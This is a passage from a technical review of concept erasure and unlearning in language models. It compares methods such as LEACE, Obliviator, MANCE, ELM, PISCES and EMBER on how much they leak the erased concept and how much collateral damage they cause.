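By these ratios, a model that keeps 90% of its ability to choose an answer after damage keeps about 85% of its ability to write the answer, 77% when it must use the template and 43% when it must write the answer twice. Most failures in the last format were failures to follow the template, and the output often still contained the correct answer. A strict format therefore makes damage look worse than it is, while multiple-choice tests are less sensitive to it.

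Wang and Bagci damaged weights rather than erasing a concept, so applying their results to scrubbing is a guess. The guess is reasonable because damaged weights also disturb the states at every layer. If it is right, the collateral damage from scrubbing would first remove rare facts and answers that had only a small margin over the alternatives, whether or not they relate to part of speech.

This suggests a way to separate reliance on the concept from general damage. Researchers could measure how much each of a model's abilities declines under random damage, then scrub the concept and see which abilities decline more than the general order of fragility predicts. Wang and Bagci made predictions of this kind for compression. They estimated the strength of the damage from four tasks and predicted accuracy on the other twelve with a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20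 to 21 when assuming that every ability declines equally. An effect of scrubbing would have to be fairly large to stand out against that error. The method also seems to work only for short answers. Only 10 of 16 combinations of a model with a long-form task, such as multi-step reasoning or writing code, kept their place in the order.

In their study, the increase in a model's loss on a fixed text also did not reliably predict how much of its ability to answer questions it had lost. They fitted the relation on seven models and applied it to the eighth, leaving out each model in turn. Over all the held-out conditions together, the predictions were worse than guessing the average (R² of −0.88). Two scrubbed models with the same loss could therefore have kept very different amounts of knowledge.

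### Narrower concepts and newer models

Part of speech is a very broad concept, since every word has one. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) scrubbed narrower grammatical concepts from a small network with three layers that process the input and three that produce the output. They trained it from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. The training sentences used phrases such as "on the table" to describe only direct objects, while the test sentences used them to describe indirect objects or subjects.

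The full network did poorly on these sentences, so Kumon and Yanaka searched it for a subnetwork that did better. For phrases attached to indirect objects, they found one with 91% accuracy in both tasks. Scrubbing all information about phrase boundaries reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Scrubbing only the boundaries that involve a described indirect object did much less harm, even though the test consisted of those constructions. They conclude that the subnetwork partly solves the task without using the grammar.

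A narrow edit that removed the information about phrases describing direct objects considerably improved accuracy on phrases attached to subjects. That information had apparently been causing the subnetwork to make errors. The network did rely on it, but a researcher who measured reliance by the drop in accuracy would have missed this.

They also tested whether the removal damaged other information, using a task that needs no grammar, translating the content words one by one. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which a newly trained linear classifier got every content word right.

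| | Unedited | Phrase boundaries scrubbed | Grammatical relations scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 90.1 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Subnetwork for indirect objects | 87.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Subnetwork for subjects | 88.0 | 81.2 | 88.2 |

The losses are mostly small, and the scores vary by several points between training runs. The small losses are the most direct evidence that scrubbing can leave unrelated information intact. But the classifier was trained on the edited states, so it can correct for distortions that would cause errors in the network's own frozen layers. The network also has only six layers, so damage has little chance to accumulate, and Kumon and Yanaka caution that their results may not transfer to larger models.

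The closest tests in larger and newer models edit one direction per layer. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) applied a variant of LEACE to the output of every self-attention layer in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Setting the edit's strength to 1 erases the concept, setting it to 2 reverses the concept's direction, and higher values exaggerate the reversal.

One experiment reversed toxicity in Llama 2 7B at a strength of 5. Another language model rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well the outputs still expressed four concepts unrelated to toxicity, such as sarcasm and mathematics. The rating was 8.46 before the edit and 8.47 after it. Ordinary steering, which treats the coordinates as uncorrelated and equally variable, lowered the rating to 3.11 at the same strength. As with SAL, ignoring the correlations between coordinates caused damage when the edit was repeated at every layer.

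The LEACE variant, however, achieved little, reducing measured toxicity only from 0.371 to 0.346. In one test on concrete concepts such as animals, the target concept still scored 8.6 out of 10 at the strength that corresponds to erasure, so the model kept writing about it almost as before. Gaintseva and colleagues estimate the covariance of the states once per model, which suggests that they fit the layers separately on the unedited network. That may be one reason the concept survived. Another may be that the prompt names the concept, as in a request for a story about a horse, and the parts of the network outside the edited outputs can still transmit that word.

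Tests at single layers also suggest that narrow edits can have mixed effects. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses LEACE to remove one direction for negation at each layer of BERT in turn. At layer 6, accuracy on a test of inferences involving negation fell from 59% to 45.7%. But averaged over the deeper layers, erasing negation slightly improved results on the same test, apparently because it also removed misleading similarities between sentences. If such gains and losses also occur when all the layers are edited together, they could partly cancel out, so a small total change would not mean that each edit had little effect.

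## What it costs to remove nonlinear traces of a concept

LEACE can hide gender from every linear classifier, but a nonlinear one can often still detect it. Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to the middle-layer representations of the biographies in 13 language models, and a small neural network still identified gender correctly 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the majority gender. For Llama 3.2 3B, the network was correct 88.9% of the time. Removing these nonlinear traces requires a much larger change to the vectors, which risks damaging more of the remaining information.

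### Why equal averages are not enough

Suppose one coordinate is −2 or 2 for men and −1 or 1 for women, with each value equally common. Both averages are zero, so a linear classifier gains nothing from this coordinate. A classifier that squares it gets 4 for every man and 1 for every woman.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, showed that a classifier that uses polynomials of degree N does no better than a constant guess if all groups have the same moments up to order N. For the usual training loss, this condition is also necessary. First-order moments are the averages of single coordinates, second-order moments are the averages of products of two coordinates, and so on. For a vector of 768 numbers, linear guardedness requires equalising 768 averages. Blocking quadratic classifiers adds the averages of 295,296 products of two coordinates, and blocking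 cubic ones adds the averages of about 76 million products of three. To block every classifier, the eraser has to give the groups identical distributions.

A projection can equalise the averages by removing one direction, but it may have to remove far more to equalise the spreads. If women's vectors vary more than men's in every direction, any direction the projection keeps still shows the difference, so it has to remove them all. If the spreads differ along every axis, the projection can keep the most dimensions when women vary more along half of the axes and men vary more along the other half. Even then, a projection that makes the spreads exactly equal can keep at most 384 of 768 dimensions.

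A nonlinear eraser can sometimes remove a concept while keeping other information stored in the same coordinate. In the example, it can replace every positive value with 1.5 and every negative value with −1.5. This removes gender and, if the sign indicates profession, fully preserves profession. A projection could only delete the coordinate and lose both. But because a nonlinear eraser can merge any two vectors, it can also merge vectors that differ in ways nobody has labelled. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* warns that nonlinear functions may harm information unrelated to the concept, and its method learns a projection instead.

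An eraser that uses the concept labels can still leave traces of the concept. Quirke and Belrose derived an eraser that applies a different transformation to each class, giving all classes the same mean and covariance while changing the data as little as possible. When they trained image classifiers on the edited images, some modern networks eventually reached a lower loss than on the unedited images, because each class's transformation had left its own traces. A version that applies the same transformation to every class avoided this but left some of the quadratic information in place. They conclude that the known quadratic erasers are unreliable.

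### How Obliviator measures and removes dependence

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim to make the edited vectors fully independent of the concept. This requires a measure of dependence that detects more than differences in averages, so they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

In the example, let z be +1 for men and −1 for women. The coordinate x has zero covariance with z, but x² has a covariance of 1.5. HSIC looks for revealing functions like the square. It considers smooth functions of the vector and smooth functions of the concept, finds the pairs that covary most, and adds up the squares of their covariances:

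HSIC = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Here σ₁ is the largest covariance that any pair of functions of a fixed size can reach, and each later σ is the largest covariance among functions orthogonal to the earlier ones. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the concept are independent. If the family contains only linear functions, HSIC reduces to the squared size of the cross-covariance matrix, which LEACE already sets to zero. In their slides, Akbari and colleagues show two variables whose correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.88 when each is transformed by the right function.

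Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. A kernel, which is a formula for how similar two points are, defines the whole family, and the estimate from n examples is

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n².

K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L contains the similarity of every pair of concept labels, and H subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when people with similar vectors tend to share a gender.

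Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small neural network, the encoder, to produce new vectors with low HSIC with gender and high HSIC with both the original vectors and the vectors from the previous round. In the supervised version, the new vectors must also have high HSIC with profession.
2. It looks for functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with gender. The values of the best of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

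The second step is meant to bring out useful information before the encoder erases more. Without this step, and with only one round of training, the encoder reduced both gender and profession accuracy for a while, then oscillated without reaching full erasure.

The second step also shrinks the vectors. Partway through the erasure of gender from fine-tuned BERT, a classifier could still identify the profession about 85% of the time, but the vectors had only three coordinates left. Three numbers can separate many professions, but they can't hold much of the other information in the original 768. The supervised version's high task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an unlabelled attribute survived.

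### Task accuracy on the way to chance

Akbari and colleagues measured task and concept accuracy after every round, which gives a curve instead of a single result. To measure leakage, they trained ten nonlinear classifiers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and reported the result from the most accurate one.

Obliviator brought accuracy at predicting the concept close to chance in every setting tested. On fine-tuned BERT, the best competing method left accuracy 12 points above chance for dialect when the task was detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, 13 points above for dialect in sentiment prediction, and 14 points above for gender in the biographies. On BERT as released, without task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points.

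Obliviator lost less task accuracy when it was given task labels. On the tweets, the supervised version erased dialect with little loss. Without task labels, the loss on BERT without fine-tuning was clearly larger, because the eraser protects the vector as a whole and information about mentions or sentiment is only a small part of it. Fine-tuning can make up for missing labels because it makes the task a prominent part of the vector. On fine-tuned BERT, unsupervised erasure worked well for mentions but only up to a point for the 28 professions, where the supervised version kept much more task accuracy in the late rounds.

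The last traces of gender were the slowest to remove. On BERT as released, unsupervised Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds, two-thirds of its total running time, to lower it from 60% to chance.

The curve was similar for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model about the size of BERT. Two competing methods, FaRM and KRaM, try to hide a concept by spreading out the vectors within each concept group. On GPT-2's vectors, both methods reduced the accuracy of predicting professions almost to chance, so they destroyed nearly all the information the task needed.

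The curves were better for Llama 3.2 1B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than for BERT. The supervised version did best on the DeepSeek model's vectors, where profession accuracy fell only mildly as the accuracy of predicting gender approached chance.

Skewed data had the opposite effect. Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator on DeepMoji vectors of the tweets, with a controlled dialect imbalance. The table shows sentiment accuracy at successive stages of unsupervised erasure.

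| Share of one dialect among happy tweets | Unedited | Dialect accuracy at 75% | At 65% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

When dialect and sentiment are unrelated, almost complete nonlinear erasure of dialect lowers performance on sentiment by less than one point. In the 80% setting, it lowers performance by 14.6 points. The linear method SAL caused no loss at 80% in a similar experiment by Shao and colleagues, so most or all of the damage here comes from the stricter goal of removing nonlinear traces.

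Akbari and colleagues attribute the trend to a biased estimate of HSIC from a skewed sample, which is correct if the target is the balanced population. But an unlimited supply of tweets with the 80% mix would not help, because sentiment itself predicts dialect in that mix. An output independent of dialect must then lose information about sentiment, by the limit that holds for any eraser.

### Does the loss come from the model or from the world?

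Akbari and colleagues infer from the DeepSeek result that the trade-off indicates the dependencies a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real link between gender and profession. Their argument is somewhat convincing because the biographies and labels are the same for every model. The link between gender and profession is therefore also the same, so it can't explain why DeepSeek's vectors lose less than BERT's.

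The experiment on skewed tweets limits this inference. The loss rose from 1 point to 15 when only the link in the data changed and the model stayed the same, so the link and the model's way of encoding it both matter. In the biographies, professions differ in their share of women, so a vector that reveals the profession perfectly also reveals at least some information about gender. Better models may get close to that minimum but can't go below it.

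The eraser itself also contributes to the loss. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham compared their reconstruction-based eraser, which uses no profession labels, with Obliviator on the same vectors. The table shows profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator appear to run from the unsupervised to the supervised version.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Obliviator | Simai and colleagues |
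|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

On BERT, at least 13 points of the loss with Obliviator were avoidable, so its curve can't be read as a property of BERT alone. The new eraser does a little better on DeepSeek than on BERT, 76% against 74%, which is a much smaller difference between the models than supervised Obliviator shows. (The Llama row allows more leakage than the others, so it isn't comparable with them.)

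Simai and colleagues trace the weakness to using HSIC to measure preservation. HSIC is a good test of whether any dependence remains, because zero means independence, but a high value does not mean that a vector has kept the most information. Relabelling the edited vectors one-to-one loses no information but can change HSIC a great deal, because the value depends on how the vectors are arranged geometrically. An eraser that maximises HSIC may therefore produce vectors whose arrangement gives a high value under the kernel, rather than vectors that keep the most information.

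### MANCE and the manifold hypothesis

All of these erasers can move a vector to a place where the original network never puts one. Avitan and colleagues suspect that this causes much of the collateral loss. They assume that the vectors of natural inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension than the full space. Their manifold constraint hypothesis predicts that if two edits erase the concept equally well, the one that stays on the manifold will do less harm to other concepts.

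Their method, MANCE, works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to predict the concept from the current vectors. For each vector, compute the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which those neighbours vary most.
3. Project the direction from step 1 onto the directions from step 2, giving more weight to those with more variation.
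4. Move the vector along the result by at most a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE runs 60 such rounds and retrains the network every eight rounds. Suppose the prediction changes fastest along (0.6, 0.8), but the neighbours vary only horizontally and are 5 units away on average. The vector moves horizontally by at most 0.5 in that round, even though a vertical move would change the prediction more.

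The cap applies to each round separately, so 60 rounds could move a vector by up to six times the distance to its neighbours if that distance stayed the same. MANCE keeps the vector near natural ones by looking up new neighbours at every position the vector reaches.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the spreads of the two groups differ most. These simple edits were enough to remove traces of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, but they left gender predictable at 14.8 points above chance. Removing more directions of unequal spread did not reduce leakage and began to harm the control concepts.

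### Leakage within a damage budget

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine 13 language models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. The other 80 use 40 attributes of face photographs, each tested once with strongly correlated controls and once with weakly correlated ones. The next table gives the average leakage in the text settings when the control concept may lose at most 1 or 5 points of accuracy. The number in brackets is the number of settings in which the method stayed within that limit. IGBP is an older nonlinear method that pushes vectors towards a neural network's decision boundary.

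| Method | At most 1 point lost | At most 5 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 of 39) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE alone | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |

MANCE++ removes essentially all measurable leakage while losing at most 5 points. Under the stricter limit of 1 point, the simpler combination of LEACE and MANCE is arguably better, since it leaks slightly less and covers five more settings. MANCE also helps after other erasers. Adding it to INLP lowered average leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points under the same 1-point limit.

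The last row is the test of the hypothesis. This variant follows the network's direction through the full space without projecting it, and it does much worse. In Mistral 7B, with at most 5 points lost, it leaves 28.6 points of gender leakage and MANCE++ leaves none. (Its average rises with the budget only because the larger budget lets in harder settings.)

Avitan and colleagues credit the manifold constraint for the difference, but the variant also drops the cap on each vector's step. Instead, it multiplies every step by 29.31, the average factor in MANCE++. If the variant otherwise uses MANCE's update formula, a vector with a component of 1 along the erasing direction ends up with about −28, however close its neighbours are. Some of the damage may come from such large steps. Testing a variant with the cap but without the projection would settle whether the manifold constraint explains the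 difference. Until then, the evidence favours small local steps at least as much as steps along the manifold.

For the photographs, the results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With a budget of 1 point, MANCE++ had an acceptable edit for 39 of the 40 attributes when the controls were weakly correlated, but for only 19 when they were strongly correlated. At 3 points, the counts were 40 and 34. Obliviator had an acceptable edit for 15 attributes with weakly correlated controls and 2 with strongly correlated ones at 1 point, and for 29 and 15 at 3 points.

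An acceptable edit need not erase much, so it is more informative to count the attributes that each method brought to within half a point of chance:

| Method | Weakly correlated controls, 1 point / 5 points | Strongly correlated controls, 1 point / 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 26 / 26 | 26 / 26 |
| Obliviator | 15 / 37 | 2 / 30 |
| MANCE alone | 32 / 35 | 23 / 31 |
| MANCE++ | 35 / 40 | 15 / 33 |

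In the hardest column, INLP, an older linear method, succeeds on 26 attributes and MANCE++ on 15. The preparatory edits are a likely reason, since LEACE alone lowered scores on the correlated controls by more than 1 point for half of the attributes. INLP's 26 successes also suggest that many attributes are easy to erase. For example, few people in the photographs are bald, so a classifier can hardly beat the majority guess even before much erasure. At the 5-point threshold, the gap between MANCE++ and Obliviator narrows to three attributes.

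The conflict is clearest for the attribute "male." With weakly correlated controls, MANCE++ erased it completely within a budget of 1 point. With strongly correlated controls, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, it had no acceptable edit at 1 point, and its best edit at 5 points left 37.3 points of leakage, as much as LEACE alone. Both tests used the same edits to the photographs and differed only in which controls had to be preserved.

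### Two verdicts on Obliviator

The two papers seem to disagree about Obliviator. In the paper that introduced it, Obliviator erases gender almost completely and outperforms every competing method. In experiments by Avitan and colleagues, it doesn't reduce gender prediction to chance in any of the 13 models, even when profession accuracy is allowed to fall by 5 points.

Most of the disagreement comes from how much damage to other information each paper allows. Akbari and colleagues run Obliviator until the concept is gone and then report the damage, which was large on BERT. A 5-point limit on damage would stop the erasure long before that. Differences in coverage also make Obliviator look worse in one comparison and better in another. On the photographs, its average leakage is close to zero only because the average leaves out the hard attributes.

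The choice of control also matters. Obliviator does well on safety when the control is helpfulness, but badly on gender when the control is profession, which is strongly related to gender. In Mistral 7B, it comes within 1 point of chance on safety but leaves 24.6 points of gender leakage.

The figure of 24.6 stays the same for every budget from 1 to 10 points. Either Obliviator's next step lowered profession accuracy by more than 10 points, or there was no next step. Avitan and colleagues report a running time of 24 seconds for gender on one model, whereas the original Obliviator paper reports 8 to 12 minutes on BERT. A faster processor and a smaller dataset explain some of this difference, but Obliviator may also have stopped early. Avitan and colleagues also trained the erasers on only 7,200 texts or 1,200 photographs, which is little data for a series of neural networks. Their results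 are a reason for caution about using Obliviator with tight budgets and small samples, but they are weaker evidence about what it can do at its best.

### What the tests can miss

Neither paper proves that the concept is gone. Obliviator's guarantee would hold if HSIC were exactly zero over the whole population, but training only lowers an estimate of it. Akbari and colleagues describe a guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

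They also found an alarming false negative. After single-stage erasure with a deeper encoder, neural network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine still got around 80% right. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks succeeded too, so the erasure had left gender in the representations in a form that was hard to learn.

This matters for MANCE, which uses the weaknesses of one neural network to edit vectors and is then tested with another network of the same general type. Its leakage of 0.0 means that this kind of probe fails. Akbari and colleagues' ten probes might find more leakage, but nobody has yet run them on vectors edited by MANCE.

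Damage is even harder to rule out, since the tests cover only attributes with labels. The tests of gender removal used profession as the control, so they don't show whether a biography's vector still contains information about where someone studied. Both papers also refit their classifiers, so they don't test whether a network's frozen layers can still use the edited vectors. Obliviator changes the number of coordinates, so its output doesn't fit back into the original network. MANCE's output does fit, but Avitan and colleagues did not test it there.

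Simai and colleagues tried their method inside a running model, but to steer the model rather than to erase a concept. They trained it on the final states of Qwen2.5 7B and shifted every state from toxic to non-toxic as the model generated text. They added only the difference between the two versions of each state, because replacing the states outright can let small reconstruction errors build up from word to word. At the strongest setting they report, the toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.018, but the text drifted further from the prompt and its perplexity under the unedited model rose from 3.44 to 6.86.

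## Erasing a body of knowledge: damage to related facts and fluent text

Gender in a biography can be labeled with one of a few values, but no label marks the inputs that draw on a language model's many facts about Harry Potter. Researchers who want to erase such a subject define it with a forget set of example texts, and usually also collect a retain set of texts whose content the model should keep. They then change the model until it can no longer answer questions about the subject. Much of the literature calls this unlearning. Unlearning has no equivalent of linear guardedness, a criterion that anyone can check on a dataset.

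Most of these methods also change the network's weights instead of its vectors, so the edit stays in place for every text the model processes, including texts unrelated to Harry Potter.

### Shared facts, words and neurons

A subject has no clear boundary. In the Harry Potter novels, Harry's train leaves from King's Cross, but King's Cross is also a real station in London, and a model may store the two facts in overlapping ways. Harry is also the name of a British prince, so an edit that makes the model process the name incorrectly will damage its knowledge of both the novels and the prince.

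The model's internal components overlap too. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which researchers think stores much of a model's factual knowledge. Its output is a weighted sum of stored vectors,

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where the vector vᵢ belongs to neuron i and is fixed after training, while the weight aᵢ depends on the input. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, explain that one of these vectors can serve several concepts and that one concept can be spread over several vectors. Suppose a vector is 3 parts "wizards" and 2 parts "railways". Deleting it makes the model worse at both, and keeping it leaves some of the wizards behind.

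Projections can also damage related information, as when erasing a gender stereotype weakened Llama 2's use of factual gender. A body of knowledge is a much larger target, and training a model to forget it can alter many weights at once.

### Training a model to write like a novice

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which has three main aims. The model should lose all knowledge of the erased subject, keep its other abilities, and still write fluent text when asked about that subject. The last aim matters because a model that answers questions about Harry Potter with gibberish has lost fluency as well as knowledge.

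ELM compares the model's predictions under two introductions to the same text. One presents the writer as an expert on the subject and the other as a novice. The target for training is

new P(word) ∝ P(word) × [P(word | novice) / P(word | expert)]^η,

where every probability comes from the unedited model and η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the model continues "The headmaster of the school was" with "Dumbledore" 80% of the time and "old" 20% of the time. After the expert introduction the split is 90 to 10, and after the novice introduction it is 30 to 70. With η = 1, "Dumbledore" gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.27 and "old" gets 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. The new probabilities are 16% and 84%.

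The full training loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ L_erase + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_fluency.

L_erase pulls the model towards the new probabilities on the forget set. L_retain keeps the model's original probabilities on other text. L_fluency trains the model on continuations generated with the new probabilities, so that it learns to keep writing after a question about the erased subject. The two largest models tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, did not need L_fluency. Gandikota and colleagues apply the changes through low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to the weights) in a few early layers.

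They tested ELM by erasing knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared it with methods including WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method that trains the model on altered text, and RMU, which trains the model to produce random internal activations on the forget set. Fluency in the table is the perplexity that a separate language model assigns to the edited model's answers, and lower is better.

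| | Harry Potter questions | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.4% | 47.0% | 3.6 |
| RMU | 51.0% | 44.2% | 3.7 |
| WhoIsHarryPotter | 58.6% | 43.1% | 3.4 |
| ELM | 38.3% | 45.3% | 3.4 |

Guessing gives 25% on the Harry Potter questions, so ELM removed about two-thirds of the above-chance performance. It also did the least damage to MMLU. RMU's weak result may be partly due to its settings, since Gandikota and colleagues say that a more thorough search for settings might improve it.

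None of the methods made the text less fluent here, but some did in the main experiments, which covered specialised technical subjects. On Zephyr 7B, the perplexity of the answers rose from 6.0 to 24.8 with RMU and 25.0 with RepNoise, a method that adds noise to the model's representations. Both produced incoherent text. With ELM, the perplexity was 10.9. On two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the text stayed fluent by this measure after RMU and RepNoise, but these methods left far more of the target knowledge in place than ELM did, so weaker edits may explain the fluency.

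Perplexity is an unreliable measure of fluency because repetitive nonsense is easy to predict. In one variant of ELM, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the targets for both erasure and fluency with random ones. A sample of its output repeats a meaningless word with a running number, yet its average perplexity was 9.5, lower and therefore better than the full method's 11.0. They acknowledge that ELM's text is sometimes fluent without making sense. This may be because they set the strength, η, to 500. At that setting, the formula gives nearly all the probability to the word whose probability increases by the largest factor when the novice introduction replaces the expert one, even if that word was very unlikely under the unedited model.

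The other variants show that L_retain and the low-rank restriction both protect the rest of the model. Without L_retain, Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, about the level of guessing. With L_retain but without the low-rank restriction, it fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% for standard ELM. Gandikota and colleagues report that even standard ELM does some damage to the model's knowledge of subjects close to the target.

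### Editing parts of neurons and words

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, tries to separate the wizards from the railways. It edits the MLP vectors directly, without training the language model:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express a layer's output as a combination of features from a large dictionary, to split each MLP vector into features.
2. Find the words that each feature makes more or less likely, and keep the features whose words mostly concern the target. A person checks the selection.
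3. Select the MLP vectors in which one of these features is strong.
4. Set the feature to a negative value in those vectors, rebuild them and put them back into the model.

PISCES leaves the other vectors alone because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error. In the invented example, it would keep the two parts of "railways".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including baseball, golf and Harry Potter. For each concept, they asked 50 open-ended questions about it and others about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are methods for changing individual facts.

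| | Gemma 2 2B: target / similar / MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: target / similar / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 38.0 / 56.9 | 24.5 / 58.7 / 92.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 40.1 / 57.0 | 73.6 / 77.2 / 80.7 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 53.9 / 89.3 | 21.2 / 71.1 / 98.2 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 77.2 / 92.3 | 8.3 / 86.7 / 99.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 84.1 / 97.2 | 7.7 / 87.6 / 99.4 |

On Gemma, a small Google model, ELM and PISCES erased the target about equally well, but ELM cut accuracy on similar subjects by nearly half, while PISCES cut it by 16%. Much of ELM's damage was avoidable. On Llama, the differences between PISCES and RMU are well within the margins of error.

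PISCES depends on finding features that match the target concept. It worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, for which the autoencoder had clear features. Removing concepts that required more features tended to lower MMLU scores more, with a correlation of −0.64 between the number of features and the score, probably because the reconstruction errors add up.

MLP blocks are not the only place where a model stores knowledge. Before the first layer, the model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table, and the vector for "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edit this table with a method called EMBER. They express the embeddings of tokens from target and neutral texts as sums of shared features, each of which applies to only 1% of these tokens. They then identify the features that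 belong to the target and subtract them:

new embedding of token t = old embedding − δ × (sum of its target features).

Setting δ = 1 removes exactly the part attributed to the target, though removing more than that often worked better. Each concept required changes to at most 174 tokens, less than 0.14% of the vocabulary.

EMBER is meant to supplement other methods. Suslik and colleagues tested it on 18 concepts, both alone and combined with RMU or CRISP. CRISP trains a model to suppress features that are active on the target texts. The scores are percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, for which guessing gives 25%.

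| | Gemma 2 2B: target / similar / MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: target / similar / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.3 / 89.2 / 54.2 | 84.4 / 92.4 / 65.0 |
| EMBER | 49.4 / 86.4 / 53.7 | 45.8 / 85.4 / 63.6 |
| CRISP | 32.9 / 70.9 / 52.6 | 36.9 / 76.6 / 59.3 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 / 82.0 / 53.2 | 26.9 / 79.2 / 60.4 |
| RMU | 43.4 / 72.4 / 50.3 | 22.8 / 78.0 / 62.2 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 / 80.8 / 51.8 | 22.2 / 81.6 / 62.0 |

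In all four comparisons, adding EMBER improved erasure and preserved more knowledge of similar subjects. Suslik and colleagues suspect that methods that ignore the embeddings have to edit the rest of the network more aggressively to compensate. As a control, they added random noise, scaled to the size of EMBER's edits, to the same tokens. Accuracy on the target fell only to 62.2% for Gemma and 76.9% for Llama, so the direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens.

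The improvement was less clear when the model had to write its answers. Adding EMBER to CRISP on Gemma raised accuracy on similar subjects from 41.9% to 69.1%, but it also raised accuracy on the erasure target from 2.1% to 10.1%, so some of the benefit came with weaker erasure.

Erasing a concept harms fluency more for words closely tied to it. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama, using EMBER with a related edit to the MLP blocks, the model still described the scent of a rose normally. But when asked to define "romance", it wrote about a style of music instead of an emotion, and when asked for a "romantic" film, it fell into a repetitive loop. With Harry Potter erased from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. Even when the method left the embeddings alone, incoherent answers were more common for words closely tied to the erased concept, so EMBER is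 not the only cause.

### Why a general benchmark can stay flat

In CRISP's results on Gemma, the measured damage varied widely with the test. The MMLU score fell by 1.6 points, and a score for following everyday instructions did not fall. Accuracy on similar subjects fell by 18.3 points when the model chose among answers, and by 40 points, from 81.9% to 41.9%, when it wrote its own.

One reason is that none of MMLU's subjects is devoted to fantasy fiction, so a model could forget *The Lord of the Rings* with almost no effect on its score. Another is the multiple-choice format. As in Wang and Bagci's experiments, a model seems to lose the ability to write an answer sooner than the ability to pick it from a list.

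Guessing also keeps multiple-choice scores up. Unedited Gemma gets about 54% on MMLU, and random guessing would get about 25%, which is 46% of Gemma's score. In the PISCES comparison, Gemma kept 56.9% of its original score after editing with MEMIT. If the unedited score there was also about 54%, MEMIT removed roughly four-fifths of Gemma's accuracy above guessing.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for the missing knowledge directly. They extracted keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. The keyword "mix", for instance, might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. They removed any question whose answer was in the forget set. Another model then rated the answers from 1 to 10.

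The unedited models' answers to these questions never received the lowest rating. After unlearning with one of four methods, between 31.7% and 75.2% of the answers did, which usually means they were incomplete or gibberish. MMLU scores changed by between +0.1 and −2.3 points. The method that raised MMLU by 0.1 points gave the lowest-rated answers to almost a third of the neighbouring questions. MT-Bench, a general test with written answers, showed more of the damage, with scores falling from 6.7 to as low as 5.1 out of 10.

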